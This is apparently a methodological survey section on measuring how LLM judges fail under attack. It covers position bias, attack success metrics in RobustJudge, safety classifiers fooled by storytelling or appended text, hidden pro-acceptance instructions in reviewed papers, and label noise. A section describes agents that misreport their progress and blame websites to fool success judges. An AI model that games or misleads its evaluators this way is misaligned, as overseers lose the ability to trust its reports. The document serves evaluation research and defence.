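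Claude-v1's preference was partly for an assistant's name. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1 favoured the first position in 11.2% of cases and the second in 28.7%. The test was hard because the two answers were sometimes so similar that people could not tell which was better.

The order of the answers still affects recent judges' decisions. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, compare responses that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Even the most stable models reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the responses changed places. Because the responses in each pair were very similar, this figure probably overstates the problem for pairs with a large difference in quality.

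Norman and colleagues measure position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that go to the first position. On MT-Bench, it ranges from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, has a bias of 12.5 points.

This measure can hide a lot of inconsistency. For a judge that always names a winner, let f be the share of pairs in which it picks the first position in both orders, and s the share in which it picks the second position in both. Then

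share of verdicts for the first position = 50% + (f − s) / 2

If f and s are both 20%, the position bias is zero even though the order decides the winner in 40% of pairs. The position bias does set a minimum for that share. If Qwen 3 8B always named a winner, a bias of 19.2 points would mean that order decided at least 38% of its comparisons.

Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal position bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict each time. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both had a repeat reliability of at least 0.95 and a position bias above 10 points. Shi, Ma and colleagues, in *Judging the Judges*, therefore report repetition stability, position consistency and preference fairness separately.

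A fixed answer order can also make the false-preference rate meaningless. RewardBench's data always list the better answer first, so a judge that always picked the first answer would have a false-preference rate of 0%, or 100% if the order were reversed. Norman and colleagues randomised the order to avoid this.

### Combining the two orders

With two verdicts for each pair, a tester needs a rule for turning them into one rate. Let w be the share of pairs that the judge gets wrong in both orders and m the share that it gets wrong in only one. If the judge always names a winner, the three usual rules are

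average over orders = w + m / 2

wrong in either order = w + m

wrong in both orders = w

The choice makes a large difference for a judge that guesses or follows position.

| Judge | Average over orders | Wrong in either order | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin each time | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Always picks the first answer | 50% | 100% | 0% |
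| Always picks the worse answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The average of the error rates in the two answer orders is the chance that a single comparison goes wrong when the order is random, so it suits a system that judges each pair once. JudgeBench scores both orders together and in effect counts a pair as an error if the judge is wrong in either one.

Zheng and colleagues use a stricter rule, which they call the conservative approach. An answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and an inconsistent pair counts as a tie. The false-preference rate is then the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the wrong answer in both orders. This rate should be reported with the tie rate, because a judge that always picks the first answer would tie every pair and have a false-preference rate of zero.

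Zheng and colleagues also mention judging each pair once in a random order, which requires fewer judgments. Over many pairs this gives the right average, but the tester can no longer separate w from m.

If the judge can declare a tie, it may prefer the worse answer in one order and declare a tie in the other. That pair counts as half an error in the average, as a false preference under the either-order rule, and not at all under the both-orders rule.

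The clean and attacked runs need the same scoring rule, but the excess still depends on which rule that is. Suppose a judge gets 5% of clean pairs wrong in both orders and 10% wrong in only one. Under attack, it still gets 5% wrong in both orders but gets 50% wrong in only one. The excess is 20 points if errors are averaged over the two orders, 40 points if a pair counts as wrong when either order is wrong, and zero if it counts only when both are. In this example the attack has made the judge far more sensitive to position, and a tester who reported only errors in both orders would miss it.

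### How RobustJudge measures attacks

Li, Xu and colleagues built RobustJudge, a framework that automates attacks on judges. It covers 15 attack methods, eight defences and 13 judge models, on tasks ranging from translation and summarisation to code and mathematics.

Each item takes its reference answer from an existing dataset. A small open model, OpenChat-3.5, writes a deliberately poor answer, and people check that it has the intended defects. The attack changes only the poor answer. The judge then compares the altered answer with the reference in both orders. Every pair therefore has a known better answer, and the setup matches the usual threat model.

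The pairwise attack success rate, P-ASR, is

P-ASR = verdicts that do not choose the reference, in both orders together / (2 × number of pairs)

This is the average over orders. The formula differs slightly from the description of the test. Under the description, an attack succeeds only if the judge selects the poor answer, but under the formula, a tie, a refusal or an unreadable verdict would also be a success. Li and colleagues define the pairwise verdict as a choice between the two answers, so ties shouldn't arise, but a judge under attack may still refuse or return an unreadable verdict.

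A larger problem is that P-ASR doesn't subtract the clean error rate, although RobustJudge's measures for single scores compare each score with the one before the attack. A judge that picks at random has a P-ASR of 50% with no attack, and so does one that always picks the first answer.

The strongest method, which combines several simpler attacks, reached a P-ASR of 51.06% on machine translation. A figure of 51% can arise in very different ways, as three hypothetical judges show.

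| Judge | Clean error rate | Errors when the attacked answer is first | Errors when it is second | P-ASR | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the attack on half the pairs | 2% | 51% | 51% | 51% | 49 points |
| Mostly picks the first answer, but only under attack | 2% | 98% | 4% | 51% | 49 points |
| Mostly picks the first answer, attack or no attack | 50% | 98% | 4% | 51% | 1 point |

The unattacked answers in RobustJudge are poor on purpose, so a competent judge should rarely prefer one. If the judges were competent, most of the 51.06% is due to the attack. That is plausible, but several of the judges are small models. Applying the same formula to the unaltered pairs would measure how often the judges prefer the poor answer without an attack.

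The split by order also matters. P-ASR is the average of the either-order rate and the both-orders rate. Because the either-order rate can't exceed 100%, the share of pairs judged wrongly in both orders must be at least 2 × P-ASR − 100%, and it can't exceed P-ASR itself. If P-ASR is 51.06%, that share could be anywhere from about 2% to 51%. Under Zheng and colleagues' rule, which declares a winner only when an answer is preferred in both orders, the attack might almost never win, or it might win about half the time.

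P-ASR is much easier to interpret near its extremes. Li and colleagues tested four small open models on translation with three widely used judge prompts. Under one attack, Mistral-7B had a P-ASR of 96.25% with the Arena-Hard prompt. By the same calculation, it did not choose the reference in either order on at least 92.5% of pairs, which neither guessing nor a fixed preference for one position could explain. Llama-3.1-8B had a P-ASR of 0% under the same attack and prompt, which shows even without a clean run that the attack added no errors.

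The prompt made a large difference. With a plainer prompt, Mistral-7B's figure under that attack was 37.5%. Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 0% to 73.33% with a prompt from Google. The combined attack's P-ASR, averaged over the four models, was about 20%, 25% or 27% depending on the prompt. All three averages are well below the headline figure of 51.06% on the same kind of task, so that figure describes a particular set of judges and prompts, not the attack's general strength.

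### Choosing from more than two answers

Li and colleagues also asked OpenChat-3.5 to choose the best of several answers, one of which contained an attack. They increased the number of answers from two to ten and measured how often the judge chose the attacked one. This rate fell most sharply between two and three answers and generally stayed lower after that. They conclude that adding more answers makes the attacked one less likely to be chosen.

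Some of that fall would happen even if the judge's resistance to the attack stayed the same. A judge that picks at random chooses the attacked answer 50% of the time from two answers, 33% from three, 25% from four and 10% from ten. This rate also falls most steeply between two and three answers. To show that larger sets protect the judge, a tester would need to measure how often it chooses the same poor answer without the attack at each set size.

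The rate for ten answers also leaves out some errors. If the judge picks a bad answer other than the attacked one, the attack has failed but the verdict is still wrong. This can't happen with two answers, so the rate is not simply the false-preference rate on a larger set.

The ranking of attacks changed too. In this experiment, which used text and code summaries, an attack that supplies fake reasoning consistently beat the combined attack. In the pairwise tests on translation, the combined attack had been the strongest against every judge. The strongest attack in one setup may therefore not be the strongest in another.

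### Reversals after a change of presentation

A judge can also favor an answer because of how it is presented, even when nothing in the answer is an instruction or trick aimed at the judge. In *Auditing the Judge*, Koo, Jung and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and Yonsei University, look for such effects in two steps. They first examine cases where judges disagree with people, to find features that might explain the disagreement. They then take cases where the judge and people agree, make a controlled change to the input, and check whether the judge's decision changes.

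The first step drew on 1,830 cases from five public datasets, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026). It gives these average reversal rates for five features:

| Feature | Mean reversal rate |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list format | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

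GPT-4o reversed its choice in 39.4% of cases after answers became comprehensive lists. In a separate test on held-out cases, it reversed its choice in 36.6% after a change in length. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.003 between length and GPT-4o's verdicts on MT-Bench. The 36.6% reversal rate and the low correlation can both be right, because ordinary answers differ in many ways besides length, and effects in opposite directions can cancel in a correlation. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence that a judge will withstand a deliberate change in length.

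It is less clear how many of these reversals are errors. The judge and the people agreed at the start, so the reversal rate resembles the rate of false preference among pairs first judged correctly. But the people chose between the original texts, and they might also prefer an answer once it is a well-organised list. A stronger focus on implementation could also add something the reader needs. Professional tone is a safer test because it is less likely to change what the answer offers.

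People would have to compare the rewritten pairs to determine which of the judge's reversals are justified. Suppose the judge reverses its choice on 39 of 100 pairs and people reverse theirs on 15, including 12 of the same pairs. The judge then makes 27 unjustified reversals and misses three justified ones, for 30 errors in all. An error rate of 39% would be too high, and some of the 30 errors could still be due to random variation between runs.

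As a remedy, Koo and colleagues estimate the effect of each feature and remove it from the judge's decision. EconoTimes reports that this corrected about 31.8% of the shifts the researchers attribute to bias. Restoring the original verdict improves the judge only on pairs where people would still make the original choice, but whether they would is uncertain here too.

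## False acceptance and inflated scores when a judge grades one answer

When a judge labels single answers, an attacker usually wants a bad answer to pass. In the extreme case, the judge accepts a meaningless answer as correct. The main measure is therefore the rise in the false acceptance rate. When the judge gives numerical scores instead, the attacker wants a higher score, and the tester has to decide how large an increase counts as damage.

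### How accuracy can hide an attack

Because accuracy combines both kinds of error, its drop does too. With b again as the share of bad outputs,

accuracy drop = b × rise in false acceptance rate + (1 − b) × rise in false rejection rate

An attack that makes a judge more lenient raises false acceptance and lowers false rejection, so the two terms partly cancel.

Eiras and colleagues ran their tests on 50 harmful and 50 safe responses. Besides the storytelling style, they tried a news style and bullet points. They also tried to mislead the judge by adding to the original responses an instruction addressed to it, harmless text after the response, or harmless text on both sides. The table shows some of the results.

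| Judge | Input | Accuracy | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge | Original | 83% | 12% | 22% |
| | Storytelling | 75% | 36% | 14% |
| | Harmless text after | 84% | 24% | 8% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | Original | 92% | 4% | 12% |
| | Harmless text after | 93% | 8% | 6% |
| | Harmless text on both sides | 84% | 28% | 4% |
| ShieldGemma | Original | 70% | 50% | 10% |
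| | Harmless text after | 82% | 28% | 8% |
| | Harmless text on both sides | 54% | 90% | 2% |
| WildGuard | Original | 93% | 2% | 12% |
| | Storytelling | 91% | 12% | 6% |
| | Harmless text on both sides | 50% | 100% | 0% |

Under the storytelling style, the HarmBench judge passed 12 more harmful responses and failed four fewer safe ones. That is a net increase of eight errors in 100 items, so accuracy fell by only 8 points while false acceptance tripled. Harmless text after the response doubled false acceptance for both the HarmBench judge and LLaMA Guard 3, yet the accuracy of both went up by a point. (Each group has only 50 responses, so one response moves a rate by two points, and the smallest changes could be chance.)

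The cancellation gets worse when harmful items are rare, as they are in most real traffic. If 10% of responses were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, storytelling would raise the HarmBench judge's accuracy by about 5 points. WildGuard's accuracy would rise from 89% to 90% under an attack that makes it pass every response.

Adding harmless text after the response raised ShieldGemma's accuracy by 12 points. Both of its error rates fell, so the change did help on these items. But ShieldGemma passed half of the harmful responses before any attack, and adding harmless text on both sides of the response raised that to 90%. Its average accuracy over the three attacks is 69%, one point below the original, so a reader who saw only the average would conclude that the attacks hardly affected it.

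The paper's text twice reports the rate after alteration as if it were the increase in that rate. It says that WildGuard's rate rose by 0.12 under storytelling and that the HarmBench judge's rate rose by 0.24 under appended text. The paper's tables show that WildGuard's rate rose by 0.10, to 0.12, and the HarmBench judge's rose by 0.12, to 0.24.

The HarmBench judge looks like the most resistant of the four, but that depends on the strength of the attack. Its false acceptance rate reached 94% when Eiras and colleagues made the appended text much longer.

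### Who alters the good outputs?

Eiras and colleagues altered both the safe and the harmful responses. That makes sense for a change of style, which could affect any response. It is less realistic for an attack, because someone with a safe response has little reason to disguise it. In practice, a judge would mostly see altered harmful responses and unaltered safe ones, so the fall in false rejections would not happen.

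A tester can allow for this by combining the false acceptance rate under attack with the false rejection rate on clean inputs. For the HarmBench judge with harmless text added after the response, these rates are 24% and 22%, so accuracy on a balanced set is 77%. By this measure, the attack lowers accuracy by 6 points instead of raising it by 1. WildGuard's accuracy under its worst attack is 44%, below the 50% it would get by passing every response, because it still fails some of the unaltered safe ones.

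Altering the good outputs still helps show how the judge has changed. If false acceptance rises and false rejection falls, the judge has become more lenient. If both rise, leniency alone can't explain the change. Eiras and colleagues found that an added instruction raised the false acceptance rate of Selene Mini, a general-purpose judge from Atla, from 6% to 90% and its false rejection rate from 16% to 90%, leaving it 10% accurate. The judge may have reversed most of its verdicts, or it may have mostly given unreadable verdicts that the testers counted as errors.

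If a judge gives a numerical score and has only become lenient, a stricter pass mark may help, but it won't if the judge can no longer tell good responses from bad. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested a judge called JailJudge by measuring the probability that it rates a random harmful response as more harmful than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. On responses that one model produced under various attacks, JailJudge scored between 0.48 and 0.64, so no pass mark would have made it accurate.

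### Agents that misreport their own work

An AI agent works in steps to carry out a task, such as booking a hotel through a website. Developers often have an LLM judge decide whether the agent succeeded by reading a record of the run, which includes screenshots, the agent's actions and its written reasoning. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tests how misleading reasoning affects the judge's decision.

A first experiment compared two agents built on the same model. One was told to report problems plainly, and the other to sound confident and play problems down. They completed about the same number of 50 web tasks, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 22.9 percentage points. Tone may not explain the whole gap, because GPT-4o also passes many failed runs with unaltered reasoning.

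The main experiment removes this problem by using paired inputs. The researchers took 800 recorded runs and had a model rewrite only the reasoning. The actions and screenshots stayed the same, so whether the agent succeeded couldn't change. Two kinds of rewriting changed only the tone, making the agent sound confident or careful. The other three invented progress, blamed the website for difficulties, or redefined the task to fit what the agent had done. Across nine judges, invented progress did the most damage on average and a careful tone did the least.

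### Why F1 did not predict robustness

Many papers summarise a judge's clean performance with F1, which combines two shares: how many of the passed runs were real successes, and how many of the real successes passed. With success as the positive class, it equals

F1 = 2 × successes passed / (2 × successes passed + false acceptances + false rejections)

The formula adds the two kinds of error together, so a judge can have the same F1 whether it is too strict or too lenient. The rates in *Gaming the Judge* imply 440 successful and 360 failed runs, which gives these counts on the original reasoning:

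| Judge | F1 | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.865 | 23 of 360 | 87 of 440 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.855 | 56 of 360 | 70 of 440 |
| GPT-4o | 0.850 | 105 of 360 | 37 of 440 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o have almost the same F1, but invented progress raised the false acceptance rate by about 7.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 27.3 points for GPT-4o.

The clean false acceptance rate would have been a better guide here, since GPT-4o already passed 29% of failed runs and Claude Sonnet 4 only 16%. But it is not reliable in general. WildGuard had the lowest clean false acceptance rate of the judges Eiras and colleagues compared, and it failed completely under attack.

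### Absolute and relative increases

*Gaming the Judge* reports the rise in false acceptance both in percentage points and relative to the clean rate. The two figures can differ widely, as they do for reasoning that blames the website.

| Judge | Clean false acceptance | Under attack | Absolute increase | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6.4% | 13.9% | 7.5 points | 117% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.6% | 23.4% | 7.8 points | 50% |

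The attack makes each judge pass about eight more of every 100 failed runs. The relative increase is more than twice as large for o4-mini because it passes fewer failed runs than Claude Sonnet 4 before the attack. Under attack, o4-mini still passes fewer, 13.9% compared with 23.4%. A developer choosing between the two would learn more from these attacked rates than from the absolute or relative increase.

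A reported percentage increase can also be ambiguous, because it may be relative or in percentage points. In a test of majority voting, *Gaming the Judge* reports that the increase in GPT-4o's false acceptance rate under invented progress fell from nearly 93% with four judgments per run to about 84% with 32. These must be relative figures, because adding 93 points to a clean rate of 29% would give more than 100%. If the clean rate stayed near 29%, using eight times as many judgments reduced false acceptance by only 2 or 3 percentage points.

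### The flip rate for failed runs

The paper's judgment flip rate is the probability that a judge changes its verdict from failure to success when the reasoning changes. For GPT-4o under invented progress it is 41.8%, well above the 27.3-point rise in false acceptance, mainly because the two measures have different denominators. The rise is a share of all failed runs, while the flip rate excludes the 29% that GPT-4o already passed, since they had no failure verdict to reverse. Dividing 27.3 by the other 71% gives about 38.5%. Runs that changed from pass to fail can account for some or all of the remaining gap, since they reduce the rise but not the flip rate.

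The paper describes this rate as covering only failure verdicts that were correct at first, which would make it the harmful flip rate, but its formula includes every failure verdict. GPT-4o wrongly failed 37 successful runs, and a switch to "success" on one of those is a lucky flip. A tester who copies the formula should apply it only to runs that really failed.

Tests of a defence should measure both false acceptance and false rejection, because reducing one can increase the other. Warning judges not to trust the agent's reasoning cut the rise in false acceptance caused by invented progress from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. But strong warnings, or removing the reasoning altogether, also increased by 10 to 20 points the share of successful runs that judges marked as failures. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that such measures mostly make judges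 stricter without making them better at telling real progress from fake.

### Score inflation

For judges that give a number, Li, Xu and colleagues define three measures in RobustJudge. The simplest is the score difference rate, or SDR, the average change in the judge's score divided by ten:

SDR = average of 0.1 × (attacked score − clean score)

An SDR of 0.2 means scores rose by an average of 2 points on a 10-point scale. An answer that already scores 9 can gain only one more point, which limits how high the SDR can go. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models graded pairs of good answers, and the averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. No attack on such answers could produce an SDR above about 0.07. RobustJudge avoids most of this problem by starting from deliberately poor answers.

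An attack may also change how good the answer is. If a rewritten translation really is better, it deserves a higher score. The improved score difference rate, or iSDR, therefore subtracts the change in quality as measured by a separate automatic metric on a scale from 0 to 1:

iSDR = average of [0.1 × (attacked score − clean score) − (attacked quality − clean quality)]

Finally, the pointwise attack success rate is the share of items whose own iSDR is above zero. Any positive value counts, however small.

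### Successes that gain the attacker nothing

Suppose a judge gives a poor translation 4 out of 10. The attacker adds some text, the judge still gives it 4, and the quality metric falls from 0.50 to 0.40 because of the added text. The iSDR for this item is

0.1 × (4 − 4) − (0.40 − 0.50) = 0 + 0.10 = 0.10

This is positive, so the attack counts as a success even though the score didn't move. "Attack success" is a misleading name for this result because the attacker gained nothing. There is still an argument for counting it, since the answer got worse and the judge should perhaps have marked it down. The table compares this item with four other invented ones.

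| Judge's score | Quality metric | Change in score × 0.1 | iSDR | Counts as a success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 4 | 0.50 to 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 5 to 4 | 0.50 to 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 4 to 6 | 0.50 to 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 4 to 6 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.20 | −0.05 | No |
| 4 to 4 | 0.50 to 0.50 | 0 | 0 | No |

In the second row, the attack counts as a success although it lowered the score. An attack could even have a 100% success rate without changing any of the judge's scores, if the added text lowered the quality metric on every item.

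So the choice of metric matters a great deal. For text, Li, Xu and colleagues use BLEURT, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. On 200 outputs, its ranking agreed well with human ratings of correctness (a rank correlation of 0.868), which supports using BLEURT to rank answers. But the subtraction assumes that a fall of 0.1 in BLEURT is equivalent to one point from the judge, and the correlation doesn't show that.

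For code, they use CodeBLEU, which compares a program's wording and structure with those of a reference program. They checked whether it changed in the same direction as human assessments. In 113 pairs, the attack left the main code intact and people saw no change in how well it worked. CodeBLEU also stayed the same in 87 of these pairs, but it rose or fell in the other 26. If the judge's score stays the same, each drop in CodeBLEU counts as a successful attack.

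RobustJudge treats answer quality as unchanged when no reliable metric exists for it. The iSDR then equals the SDR, and an attack succeeds only if the score goes up. RobustJudge calls this choice conservative, but it credits the attack with any real improvement in the answer. It also means that success is defined differently for translation and for some of the reasoning tasks, so their success rates aren't directly comparable.

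### Noise around zero

With a threshold of zero, random variation in the judge's scores also produces successes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) had a judge score the same 312 outputs three times. All three scores matched for 68.6% of outputs, and any two rounds differed on about 21%. If half of those differences were upward, an "attack" that changed nothing would succeed about 10% of the time. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that even the best judges disagreed with themselves about a quarter of the time.

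As with random flips, these changes tend to cancel out in the average score but not in the success rate, which counts only score increases. Li, Xu and colleagues repeat their experiments with three random seeds and report confidence intervals. This measures how stable the success rate is, but not how high it would be without an attack.

As a control, a tester could score the clean answers twice and apply the same success rule, which gives the success rate due to the judge's own randomness. A second control, adding neutral text about as long as the attack, would show how often a fall in the quality metric alone creates a success. The tester could also require a minimum rise in score, such as one full point, before counting a success.

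The success rate and the average inflation can rank judges differently. These are RobustJudge's averages over seven attacks:

| Judge | Attack success rate | Mean iSDR |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-13B | 62.3% | 0.170 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 76.7% | 0.246 |
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 0.118 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 92.1% | 0.256 |

GPT-5 has a higher success rate than JudgeLM-13B but a lower mean iSDR. An iSDR of 0.118 equals 1.2 points out of 10, and some of that may come from a fall in the quality metric rather than a rise in the score. This measure doesn't involve a decision, although Li, Xu and colleagues write that attacks "frequently alter its decisions". They correctly note elsewhere in the paper that a manipulated score doesn't necessarily change the decision.

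Scores can also change erratically with the details of an attack. Li, Xu and colleagues tested a commercial judge on Alibaba's cloud platform by adding irrelevant text of various lengths to one flawed response. The overall score ranged from about 4 to 8 out of 10 and did not rise steadily with length. For a second version of the judge, the score fell to about 1 at two lengths and rose to about 8 at another. The test used only one response, so it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, but a tester who tried only one length could have found either a large gain or a large loss.

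### When a higher score changes the decision

Many people who use a score care only whether it passes a threshold. Peer review is a good test case because reviewers give numbers and conferences make yes-or-no decisions. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 machine-learning papers with and without a hidden instruction asking for a positive review. For papers that scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction, they reported how many gained any points with it and how many reached 8, which they treat as the acceptance threshold. The table shows results for papers from the NeurIPS 2022 conference. The last column is the product of the first and third.

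| Judge | Papers below 8 on clean input | Of these, score rises | Of these, score reaches 8 | Share of all papers lifted to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.7% | 22.1% | 0.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.3% | 20.2% | 8.0% | 6% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 44.3% | 74.2% | 65.4% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | 96.4% | 94.1% | 26% |

The attack raised scores about equally often for GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5-mini, but it lifted papers to 8 or above only for GPT-5-mini. It lifted a slightly smaller share of all papers to that level for GPT-4o-mini than for Gemini-3-Flash, although GPT-4o-mini looks far more vulnerable in the two middle columns. GPT-4o-mini had already given 72% of the papers at least 8, so fewer were left to lift.

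A paper that crosses the acceptance threshold is not always a false acceptance. Conference reviewers had accepted about half of the NeurIPS papers in the sample, and the judge could have scored some of those too low on clean input.

The scoring scale also matters. For two of the three conferences, reviewers could give only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, so any increase took a paper with a 6 to the threshold of 8. On ICLR 2023 papers, GPT-4o-mini's scores rose for 91.9% of the low-scoring papers, and the same share reached 8.

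In *When Reject Turns into Accept*, Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025) found a similar split using a score out of 35, with scores above 20 in an acceptance band. Their strongest attack on GPT-5-mini raised the average score it gave by 1.84 points, but none of their 15 attacks increased its acceptance rate. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, an attack that added 2.54 points raised the acceptance rate by 13 percentage points. An average rise of about 2 points changes the decision only for papers that start just below the threshold, so its effect depends on the papers' scores before the attack.

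The acceptance rate also cannot exceed 100%, which can hide differences between attacks. For one small open model, Tulu 3, the rate rose by exactly 35.35 points under 11 of the 15 attacks. The model probably accepted about 65% of papers without an attack and all of them under each of these 11. If so, the 11 attacks may differ in strength despite their identical results.

Sahoo and colleagues also propose a combined measure that gives more weight to changed decisions. A move from rejection to acceptance normally receives a severity of 0.9, a move into or out of the borderline band 0.4, and a move between two levels of rejection or of acceptance 0.1. A separate component measures the rise in score and counts any fall as zero, so random variation can only increase it. If half the scores rise by a point and half fall by a point, the average change is zero, but this component averages half a point.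 Like the success rate, it needs to be compared with repeated clean runs.

Some uses of a score have no acceptance threshold. When a training run uses the score as the reward, an extra 1.84 points out of 35 favours the manipulated answer even if every paper would still have been rejected.

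## Who decides that the judge was wrong

Every measure so far compares a judge's verdict with a label. If the label is wrong, a correct verdict counts as an error, and a tester may wrongly attribute that error to an attack. The choice of items matters as much, because a judge can be accurate on a broad sample of outputs but close to chance on difficult ones.

### Where labels come from

Labels for harm or writing quality are human opinions, and they depend on the annotators' instructions. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, annotators labeled a response harmful if it complied with a harmful request, even if the help it gave would not work in practice. Counting only usable help as harmful would have changed some labels, and therefore every judge's measured accuracy.

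Annotators with the same guide can still differ in a consistent way. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, had two people label 1,200 responses to jailbreak prompts. On 152 responses, one annotator chose "refusal" and the other chose "harmless compliance", and the same person chose "refusal" in 145 of them.

Maths, coding and multiple-choice questions have checkable answers, which removes most of the opinion from deciding whether a judge was wrong, but the benchmarks can still contain mistakes. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found errors in the maths set GSM8K and the exam set MMLU-Pro that had been copied unchanged into later benchmarks. RobustJudge takes some of its questions from MMLU-Pro.

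A tester can also build pairs in which one answer should be better. Li and colleagues did this for RobustJudge, but people checked the deliberately weak answers only before the attack. Some of the attacks can rewrite the whole response, so the altered answer may be better than the one people checked. The pairwise success rate doesn't account for this.

The rule for building pairs may also miss what makes an answer good. In RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, some pairs contain a very short answer labeled better and a detailed answer with a planted error. Land and Bikel found cases where the short answer's lack of detail was arguably a worse fault than the planted error.

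### How common wrong labels are

Land and Bikel ran 114 models on about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks, including RewardBench and JudgeBench. They flagged items on which stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to reject the label. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong label or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. These figures imply that roughly 6% or 7% of the items they analysed have one of these problems.

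However, they used language models to decide which labels were wrong, so a mistake that the models share would count as a labelling error. Human checks can lead to a different conclusion. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) took 50 of the RewardBench items that its ten best models most often got wrong and collected three new human labels for each. The majority agreed with the original label on 98% of the items.

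The error count also depends on how strict the checker is. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined 450 suspicious pairs from HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 191 labelling errors. The count fell to 118 when at least two of three models had to confirm each error, and to 38 when all three had to.

An error rate among suspicious items can't be assumed to hold for the whole benchmark. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audited cybersecurity questions on which at least half the models chose the same supposedly wrong answer. The label was wrong for 23.8% of the questions it checked and right for 65.4%. The paper does not extrapolate from these rates, because it selected questions where models disagreed with the label.

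### Random label errors shrink the drop

Suppose a judge chooses between two verdicts and a share e of the labels is wrong at random. The judge's verdict matches the label if both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = (1 − e) × true accuracy + e × (1 − true accuracy)

Subtracting the attacked figure from the clean one gives

measured drop = (1 − 2e) × true drop

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a true drop of 10 points therefore appears as a drop of 9. The table shows the calculation for a judge whose true accuracy falls from 90% to 80%.

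| Measure | With correct labels | With 5% wrong at random |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 86% |
| Attacked accuracy | 80% | 77% |
| Accuracy drop | 10 points | 9 points |
| Harmful flips, share of all items | 12% | 11.5% |
| Lucky flips, share of all items | 2% | 2.5% |
| Total flip rate | 14% | 14% |
| Share of above-chance accuracy lost | 25% | 25% |

When a label is wrong, a harmful flip is counted as a lucky one, and a lucky flip as harmful. Label errors therefore shrink the measured net drop in accuracy but don't change the total number of flips. They also don't change the share of above-chance accuracy lost, because they shrink its numerator and denominator by the same factor.

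Real label errors are rarely uniform and symmetric. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that these are the only errors under which the best classifier always ranks first. In one of its examples, asymmetric errors made 42% of the labels wrong, and the classifier that scored highest on those labels was 18% less accurate than the best available.

If an alteration misleads both the judge and the people who label the altered text, the measured drop in the judge's performance will be too small. The same problem arises in medicine when the "gold standard" used to evaluate a test is itself imperfect. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that a test looks worse than it is if its errors are independent of the gold standard's, and better than it is if both tend to err on the same patients.

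### When the alteration changes the right answer

An alteration can also make a correct label out of date. Suppose it reverses which answer is better in 3% of pairs, and the judge remains 90% accurate on the pairs as they now stand. The tester, still using the old labels, gets

0.97 × 90% + 0.03 × 10% = 87.6%

The judge appears to lose 2.4 points although it is as good as before. It matches the old label on the 97% of pairs where nothing important changed whenever it is right, and on the other 3% only when it is wrong. In general, with c as the share of pairs whose right answer changes,

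false drop = c × (2 × accuracy − 1)

This penalty is largest for the best judges. A perfect judge would appear to lose 3 points, while one that guesses would lose nothing. A judge that repeated its old verdicts despite the alteration would look completely robust.

To find out how often this happens, a tester can ask people to relabel a sample of the altered items. The annotators shouldn't know the old label, the judge's verdict or whether the item was altered. A radiologist who knows that a test was positive can search the reference scan harder for disease, and an annotator who knows the old label may similarly look for reasons to confirm it.

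The sample also needs some unaltered items, because people disagree with some labels even when the text hasn't been changed. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested nine attacks that swap words in film and service reviews. In this part of the test, 378 participants labelled reviews as positive or negative and never saw both versions of the same review. Participants matched the dataset's label on 88.78% of the original reviews and 71.86% of the altered ones.

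The other 28% can't all be counted as changed labels, since people also mismatched 11% of the originals. If participants read both kinds of text equally well, the share of changed labels is about 22% by the formula above. Clumsy wording may have confused some readers without changing the right label, so the true share could be lower. Match rates ranged from 55.4% to 87.5% across attacks, so evidence that one attack preserves labels doesn't show that another does.

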